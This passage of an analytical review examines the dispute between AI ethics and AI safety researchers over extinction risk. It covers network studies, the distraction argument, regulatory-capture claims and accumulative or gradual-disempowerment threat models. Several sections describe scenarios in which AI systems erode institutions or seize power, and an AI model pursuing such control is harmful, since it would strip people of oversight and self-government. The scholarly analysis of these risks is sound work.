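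This figure may overstate how segregated the two communities are, because it seems to leave out many researchers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with their own side. The three percentages match exactly if the count excludes every collaboration with a mixed author, and mixed authors are 51 per cent of the people in this network. The remaining authors are still separated, since random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within one community.

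Their claim that contact depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with many others, which has little to do with the quarrel. Chains of five co-authorships connect only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, which is better evidence of distance between the communities.

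The study covers conference papers, so it misses most of what anthropologists and philosophers write. It also can't show what anyone believes about extinction, because people can share an opinion without writing a paper together.

### The extinction statement and Nature's editorial

The quarrel became open in spring 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter drew a hostile reply from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In May, Geoffrey Hinton announced he was leaving Google so that he could criticise the technology companies freely, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

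The sentence proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. Hundreds of people signed it, including academics, investors and the heads of the main AI companies. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made the danger seem worth taking seriously, but the executives' signatures also made the warning suspect, because they were building the technology they warned about. In June, at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

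*Nature* took the critics' side later that month in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate. The editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive.

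The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in a letter, which *Nature* published in October, that the governance of AI must deal with long-term risks as well. Price developed the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The title means that the greater the damage a danger could do, the less likely it needs to be for people to take it seriously. Price takes a rough benchmark from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year put the chance of a serious accident at around one in 10 million per flight. Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. *Nature*'s editors would have needed to be extremely sure that the danger was small to set it aside, and Price argues that they couldn't have had the expertise to be that sure.

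Price is right that someone who wants to ignore a huge danger needs much better evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. But the rule only helps decide which risks deserve attention, not how much they deserve. It also does little to answer the editorial's complaint about who dominates the discussion. An editor could accept the rule and still ask why the people selling the technology were getting so much time with heads of government.

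### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a more ambitious explanation of the warnings, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligence will soon transform the world
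- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a key moral priority

Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as a convenience, because spelling out each person's ties to the movements it covers had become unmanageable in Gebru and Torres's paper. Bostrom alone had ties to several. Gebru mainly wanted to show how eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by controlling who has children, had influenced both the desire to build AGI and people's ideas of what it would do. On this view, the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse come from the same bundle of ideas, whose eugenic roots discredit its proponents'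 claim to speak for humanity.

The thesis helps explain why people who feared superintelligence went on to found companies that are trying to build it. If they thought AGI would determine humanity's future, they had a reason to want to build it first.

Defenders of AI safety object that the acronym lumps together separate ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Where a belief came from also doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent the statistics of correlation, which researchers who study biased software use without endorsing his politics.

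An argument's intellectual origins matter when it depends on the values that came with them. Some longtermists argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than large benefits today, because trillions of people might live in the future. A reader who rejects longtermism has good reason to reject that argument. But the claim that AI could kill the eight billion people now alive is alarming even without longtermism, and its association with the TESCREAL ideologies has no bearing on whether it is correct.

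### Three visions of the future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how rival groups picture the future of AI. It covers one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Gebru's institute. It compares the future each text describes, who would win and lose, what science is for and how much choice people have.

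Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments create an "off switch" for its development. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance unless regulators interfere. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless the communities it harms gain power over research.

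This is a fair criticism of DAIR, which objects to other people's talk of inevitability. But three texts are a small sample, and manifestos usually tell readers that things will go badly unless they act. The comparison also shows some agreement between the two sides. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that only DAIR makes refusing to build a technology central to its vision, but the halt MIRI proposes is also a refusal, on a much larger scale.

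### The distraction argument

The critics' most common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm that AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. It leads companies to frame the debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
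2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether existential warnings cause it and whether it would distract anyone. They found no evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom. Even if the warnings had caused it, some of the extra money could go towards current problems.

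Swoboda and colleagues point to tobacco and energy executives, who dominated policy debates while playing down the risks of their products. This shows that rich companies don't need to talk about doom to get a minister's attention, but it doesn't rule out that such talk helps them.

The critics' evidence that companies steer the debate towards the distant future is thin. Companies do sometimes address present harms. In 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. But a company that apologises for an embarrassing mistake may still prefer to discuss the distant future when it has the choice.

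Their premise about politicians was better supported when they wrote. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Since then, the premises about companies and politicians have become more accurate. Executives warned of existential risk in September 2026, and by December Congress had three major bills on the most advanced models.

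The argument therefore depends more on its second premise, that these effects draw attention and resources away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't a fixed quantity, and that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and continued funding, held steady or grew while existential risk became prominent. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing racist text from training data may be a priority for someone worried about bias but nearly useless to someone worried about AI takeover.

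How much AI bias and extinction risk compete for resources depends largely on the resource. Newspaper readers can worry about both, but a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. A Senate committee is somewhere in between, because its time is limited but one law can cover both problems. Evidence that warnings about extinction don't distract readers from bias is therefore weak evidence about how foundations divide their money.

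### An experiment with headlines

The best test so far, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), studied readers in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

They assigned participants to see headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Each set had five headlines with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

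The effects of reading the existential headlines were small:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

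Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Only three of these effects were significant after the adjustment: both rises in existential capability and the first study's rise in immediate capability. The second study's drop of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, just missed the usual threshold. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, which gives some reason to think it was noise.

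The experiment is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It can't show what happens after years of such headlines, or when editors replace stories about bias with stories about extinction, because participants read only what the researchers gave them. The rating scales also let participants rate every concern highly, whereas funders and legislators often have to choose among them. The study didn't specifically recruit people in those roles.

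If anything, campaigners who rely on warnings of extinction may be the ones losing attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, which the researchers checked by testing messages on 1,063 respondents. A message that rouses few people is unlikely to crowd other issues out of public debate, though it could still influence a small number of officials.

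### Autumn 2026

The quarrel intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" and reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

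Within a week Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the journalist Natasha Lennard (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether the executives believe what they say, because talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid discussing surveillance, war and data centres. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and New York had just restricted AI in classrooms.

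Lennard's examples also count against her conclusion. If people were organising against data centres and classroom AI while existential warnings were widespread, the warnings can't have distracted them much. Lennard could reply that the executives had only just begun trying to stop this opposition. The test of that reply would be whether the opposition weakened afterwards.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI's future. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has greatly amplified the story, but it didn't invent it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that repeatedly improve their own intelligence, and Bostrom was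 writing about existential risk long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Gebru's remark to WIRED that month about the collapsing bridge was about responsibility. Emily Bender had made the complaint about marketing in May, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

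Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also argues that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse. But he defends Coxon against people who spread falsehoods about his career, and accepts that Coxon is in a position to describe what people inside the laboratories believe. This distinction is sensible, because Coxon's resignation is good evidence that some insiders are sincerely frightened but much weaker evidence that they are right.

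### Regulatory capture and the bills in Congress

Gebru's charge of regulatory capture is more specific than the charge of distraction, so people can check it against what governments do. If the warnings mainly help companies control their own regulation, the resulting rules should be voluntary or weak, protect companies from lawsuits, or disadvantage their competitors.

The voluntary standards that company leaders signed at the White House in late September fit this well. Goodman reports that the signatories included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump introduced them with praise unusual for a regulator, calling them "the most brilliant people in the world".

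A Senate draft from the same month only partly fits the charge. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, and companies might favor that trade if the states were likely to be stricter.

The three bills before Congress in December are harder to explain as capture. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. Gebru has accused the companies of trying to avoid liability, so the draft is close to what she wants.

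Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. This severe restriction could still suit the biggest companies, because smaller rivals may not be able to afford a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation partly because it concentrates power in this way. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

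None of these bills is law, and lobbyists may weaken them. Capture can also happen after a law passes, when a regulator comes to depend on the companies for staff and information. The White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor has an incentive not to upset the company that pays it.

Not everyone who warns of extinction is asking for self-regulation, however. In September the Future of Life Institute joined consumer groups such as Public Citizen in urging the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against executives who warn of extinction and then sign voluntary pledges, and much weaker against campaigners who use the same warnings to demand laws the executives may dislike.

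### Testing for group loyalty

Loyalty to AI ethics does not seem to drive the critics' conclusion, since many people who know as much but have no stake in the quarrel reach the same one. Steven Pinker, James Lewis, and Richards and colleagues all reject the extinction warnings without belonging to AI ethics. The public also agrees with the critics about which harms are more likely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate harms as more probable than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

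The complaint about distraction is also older than the open split. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues, but the study describes those stories as important. A year later, *Nature*'s editors called them fearmongering. Two texts can't establish a trend, but the harsher tone is what one would expect if the quarrel had hardened a view that people already held.

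Loyalty therefore seems more likely to affect how firmly critics dismiss the danger than whether they doubt it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Most of these researchers presumably belong to neither camp. Their answer may be a poor guide to the real danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but it is a useful record of opinion. Gebru's remark about "magical machine gods" implies a probability far below 5 per cent.

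It is also far below MIRI's near-certainty that superintelligence will destroy humanity unless governments stop it. The best-known voices on each side hold views far from the typical researcher's, in opposite directions.

Safety advocates can also be too quick to accept welcome evidence. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiment and says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The essay reasonably points out that Hoes, who called existential risk "sci-fi doom", is unlikely to have slanted the study in favour of people who worry about it. But the experiment tested newspaper readers, so it can't settle whether foundations and legislatures are being distracted.

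People's beliefs could also determine which group they join. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a good reason to join a safety group, and someone who finds the idea silly has a good reason to study bias instead. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask doctoral students for their views on extinction before they choose a group and again several years later. If loyalty matters, students who began with the same opinion should come to disagree after joining different sides. Researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network who work on both subjects would make a useful comparison, since they have less reason to defend either camp.

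Until somebody does this, agreement within either community should count for less than the number of people who agree would suggest. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably heard many of the same arguments, so their warnings aren't independent evidence. The same is true of critics who learned their reasons for dismissing the danger from one another.

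## Scholars who reach existential conclusions from similar premises

The critics all stop short in much the same place, so it is hard to test whether training, values or loyalty explains their conclusion by studying them alone. A few other scholars are a useful comparison because they also start from institutions and the everyday harms of AI, but conclude that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their arguments don't rely on a machine that sets out to conquer the world. They present catastrophe as a serious possibility, and none claims to have shown that it is likely.

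### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

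The smaller disruptions are mostly the harms that AI ethics already studies. Her sources for them include the stochastic parrots paper and Gebru's research on face-analysis software. The hypothesis adds an account of how such harms might combine:

1. Many different AI systems cause limited damage in separate parts of society. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economic, political and military subsystems.
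2. The damage spreads, because these subsystems depend on one another.
3. Some of the effects reinforce each other. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Society gradually loses its resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and correct itself.
5. A triggering event then causes failures that pass from one subsystem to the next, and the collapse is irreversible.

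Kasirzadeh takes this sequence from systems analysis, which researchers also use to study blackouts and financial crashes. She cites a work that applies Perrow's idea of normal accidents to automated trading.

### The perfect storm

She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

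By 2040, in this story, personalised propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to break into homes, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is so common that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China.

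Society is still functioning when attackers use AI to disable power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to help restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communications networks, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

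The scenario shows well how one harm can make another worse, since a blackout is much easier to get through if people have savings and trust what the authorities tell them. But Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that had become fragile enough, and the scenario's trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The last step, from worldwide disorder to permanent collapse, has the least support.

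Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Like Liu and colleagues, she replies that the modern world is far more connected. This is a good answer about how far a collapse might spread, but it doesn't explain why it would be permanent. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulating damage has become critical, and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

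### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential catastrophe that needs neither an attack nor a collapse. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't operate without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society where it didn't apply.

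A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

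Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of these reasons if it can do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies gains little from educating its citizens. They compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its people less attention. Automated police wouldn't refuse orders, and an ideology that machines spread could outlast its human believers. All of this could happen while each AI system does what its owner asked.

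People might notice the change and still be unable to stop it. A company that keeps humans in charge would lose business to one that doesn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them. Warning signs might also come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during early automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

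Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. They conclude that the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Their argument is close to Winner's account of a society that loses control of its technology without any machine wanting to take over, but it adds a reason why people might never get control back.

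The argument explains a loss of influence much better than it explains extinction. Subsistence farmers buy little from the world economy, so high prices alone wouldn't kill them. Somebody would have to take their land. Landowners and states have often taken farmers' land, but Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that this could happen everywhere.

The example of Norway also weakens the comparison with oil states. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can keep serving people after becoming less dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. No existing country can show what happens when that need disappears entirely.

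*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as a single pathway, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive. It proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This is sensible, but it depends on a government still having a reason to do it.

### Losing the capacity to respond

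*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion while ruling out many of the assumptions that critics dislike. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that no one actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an insatiable machine like the one in the paperclip story. Bales argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and that the result is an existential catastrophe.

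The part about interaction is the most useful, because Bales explains why the harms would make each other worse. They reduce society's ability to deal with any problem at all:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, including among ambitious people who can't get into the elite and decide to overthrow it.
- A series of emergencies uses up money, staff and attention, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
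- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A small group might use surveillance and automated armies to gain lasting control. People might hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in charge, and those systems might pursue measurable targets such as GDP at the expense of what people care about. Or an AI system might seize power, which would be easier in a divided society that had already given AI much of the control. This third route is the agentic account, but institutional failure has made it more plausible.

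Bales deliberately looks at how things could go wrong, and compares this to how NASA studies possible failures before a mission. Bales therefore leaves out ways AI could help and interactions that would reduce the harm, such as an early accident that might frighten governments into regulating AI carefully. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are, and Bales doesn't say that it can.

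Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question two reasons for expecting humanity to survive. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe several "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, AI stops improving before it becomes dangerous. Vredenburgh replies that this removes the danger of a superintelligence but not accumulative risk, which comes from how widely organisations use AI and how much they depend on it.

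In another story, a serious accident persuades people to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh doubts that accumulative harms would provide such a warning, citing banking as an example. For decades, deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves fell so low that it could no longer absorb a shock.

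This directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI systems will fail while little is at stake. In the banking case, small failures happened, but the system absorbed them and nobody learned enough from them. Vredenburgh proposes testing the whole system regularly, as central banks now do when they calculate how a bank would cope with a sudden crisis.

Vredenburgh also shows why governments and companies might never start being cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make 1,000 separate decisions to use AI more widely, and each adds a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Each decision looks worthwhile if its benefits are large. But if the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Officials applying a rule to avoid serious risks would get opposite answers depending on whether they considered one decision or all of them.

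### The added premises

These scholars reach existential conclusions by adding four premises to ordinary sociotechnical theory:

- Coupling: the major systems of society are so closely connected that serious trouble in one spreads to the others.
- Erosion: AI damages these systems faster than people repair them.
- Permanence: people can't recover afterwards.
- Definition: "existential" includes permanent collapse or loss of control as well as extinction.

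Coupling is the easiest to accept, at least within a country. Banks, power grids and hospitals depend on one another, and widespread use of the same few AI models could cause them to fail together. It is harder to show that the whole world would follow the same course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios tend to assume AI spreads fairly uniformly, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back on AI will fall behind. That is plausible for armies and export industries, but a country probably loses much less by keeping human judges and teachers.

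Erosion is more doubtful because it depends on the difference between two rates that nobody has measured. To see why this matters, suppose that society starts with no damage and collapses at 100 points. Each year, AI adds 5 points of damage, and people repair a fixed share of the existing damage.

| Share of damage that people repair each year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10% | Damage levels off at 50 points |
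| 6% | Damage levels off at about 83 points |
| 4% | Damage passes 100 points in the 40th year |
| None | Damage reaches 100 points after 20 years |

AI does the same harm in every row, so whether society survives depends only on the rate of repair. In the model, a trigger such as a sudden shock of 20 points would destroy the society that repairs 6 per cent a year but not the one that repairs 10 per cent. Bales in effect argues that the rate of repair falls as the damage grows, so a society could start in the top row and move down the table.

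Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. underestimate people's ability to repair the damage. In their accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and people mostly watch as their society declines. History gives reasons to expect more resistance. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In recent years, film and television writers have gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Fear of losing control to AI could itself lead people to prevent that loss.

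This is a good objection to any scenario in which society declines without a fight, but people can resist without fixing the problem. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could be violent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and policing would make protest much less effective. Jedlička also warns that past success doesn't guarantee future success, since the societies that corrected their mistakes are the ones that survived to be studied.

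The two main accounts support permanence in very different ways. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, after which survivors could begin to rebuild. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the economy and the state keep working, but people have lost the power they would need to change them. If AI could replace people in nearly every role, this loss of power would be a much better reason to expect permanence than the interconnection of the modern world. But calling a political order permanent is still a very strong claim, and rivalry between AI-run states or companies might bring one down.

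No evidence could refute the wider definition of "existential", because a definition isn't a claim about the world. Kasirzadeh and Bales both use Ord's definition, and Vredenburgh goes further by including a world in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing. For readers who reserve the word for extinction, only Kulveit and colleagues explain in much detail how gradual change could kill everyone.

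### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

Narayanan and Kapoor respond directly to Kasirzadeh in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their list of likely harms includes job losses, inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance, a polluted information environment and the decline of democracy. Most of these also appear in her perfect storm scenario. They say that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than a machine takeover, and that this change of emphasis roughly matches her distinction between decisive and accumulative risk.

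They name two differences from Kasirzadeh. They say Kasirzadeh relies largely on attackers, while "our concern is simply about the current path of capitalism". They also think these harms are "unlikely to be existential", though extremely serious.

The point about attackers is fair when applied to the perfect storm scenario, in which the final collapse begins with a cyberattack. It doesn't apply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, where companies and governments replace people because competition rewards them for it. That account is also about the path of capitalism, so the absence of attackers can't make a gradual harm less than existential.

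Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a separate argument for "unlikely". Their historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which brought terrible working conditions and inequality but also provoked socialism. The example suggests that people suffer, organise and eventually change the system. Both sides expect AI to damage institutions, but they disagree about whether people will be able to repair the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep enough control to respond, while Kasirzadeh and Bales think the damage may destroy their ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues add that industrial workers could win concessions because factories needed them, and workers replaced by AI would lack that advantage.

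Narayanan and Kapoor provide some evidence against their own optimism. They contrast car safety, where it is fairly easy to trace a harm to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about what the harms are and what causes them. Market pressure hasn't fixed social media, and regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so even by their account, the harms from the second group will be slow to fix.

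*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. Harms that develop through repeated daily use are harder to recognise and to trace to a cause than a single catastrophe, so they may get less attention than they deserve. The paper argues that accumulative risks should be considered alongside existential ones, and doesn't present them as a route to human extinction. One can therefore take accumulation seriously without assuming that the damage is permanent.

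Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore reasonable but not well supported. They rely on the historical record of societies recovering from technological upheaval, but their opponents argue that AI could remove the conditions that made recovery possible. Who is right depends partly on how completely AI replaces human work, which seems less urgent to Narayanan and Kapoor because they expect people to remain in control for decades.

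### Studying extinction without the usual methods

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, share many of the critics' complaints about research on existential risk. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism and longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total amount of wellbeing in the universe. They point out that few people hold all three views and that billionaires fund much of the field. Kemp also wrote the scenario in which the last human dies near Dunedin.

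Cremer and Kemp particularly dislike defining existential risk as a loss of potential. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Ord's definition is less specific, but they ask how much potential humanity must lose, and how permanently, before the loss counts. Nobody can answer that without first deciding what kind of future is good. The criticism also applies to Kasirzadeh and Bales, who use Ord's definition. Vredenburgh adds low wellbeing, which makes the boundary even harder to draw.

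Cremer and Kemp criticize the field's methods much as sociotechnical critics do. Like Liu and colleagues, they object that researchers look for a single overwhelming hazard, and they distrust calculations that multiply uncertain probabilities by enormous values. They also object that researchers often assume nobody can stop a technology, although a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed research in that area. They fear, too, that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Bostrom, for example, has discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones to prevent a catastrophic attack.

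They call academic work on extinction "commendable and overdue" rather than dismissing extinction as a fantasy or a distraction. They want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from what makes a future valuable. Researchers would ask how much climate change or AI adds to the overall chance of extinction, and by what routes, instead of asking whether either "is" an existential risk. Citizens' assemblies would help decide which risks are worth taking.

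Cremer and Kemp are not especially convinced by the usual arguments about AI. They say the account of how AI would cause extinction is "far from complete", and that researchers prioritize AI partly because speculation is easier when less evidence constrains it. But they also describe developing advanced AI as "particularly existentially risky", and complain that the field too rarely considers stopping it. They treat the incomplete case as a reason for better research and caution.

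### What the comparison shows about each explanation

The accumulative hypothesis avoids many of the critics' objections to existential warnings. It concerns harms they already study, doesn't require a superintelligence, and gives a reason to spend money on present problems. If one of those objections were the main reason a critic stops short of existential conclusions, that critic should find this version much easier to accept.

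Doubts about AI's capabilities can't justify rejecting the argument that AI could erode institutions, because unreliable AI that everyone depends on could erode them as much as highly capable AI could. Those doubts are still a good reason to resist *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument requires AI that can replace nearly everyone.

The comparison partly supports the explanation based on scale, because theories of institutional failure reach an existential conclusion only with extra premises about erosion and permanence. But scholars have added those premises without having to abandon systems thinking or the study of institutions. A critic who declines to add them is therefore making a judgement about the evidence, rather than being prevented by the limits of her method.

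Concern about letting people escape responsibility is a weaker explanation for why critics stop short of existential conclusions. In Kasirzadeh's account, companies, governments and criminals cause the harm, so accepting that account wouldn't excuse anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor blame capitalism and still consider existential harm unlikely, so something else must explain their conclusion.

Distrust of speculation is a better explanation, since nobody has measured the rates of erosion and repair, and the perfect storm is an invented story about 2040. Someone who rejects all forecasts could consistently refuse to judge either hypothesis. But Cremer and Kemp distrust the field's forecasts as much as most critics do, and their distrust led them to propose different methods for studying extinction.

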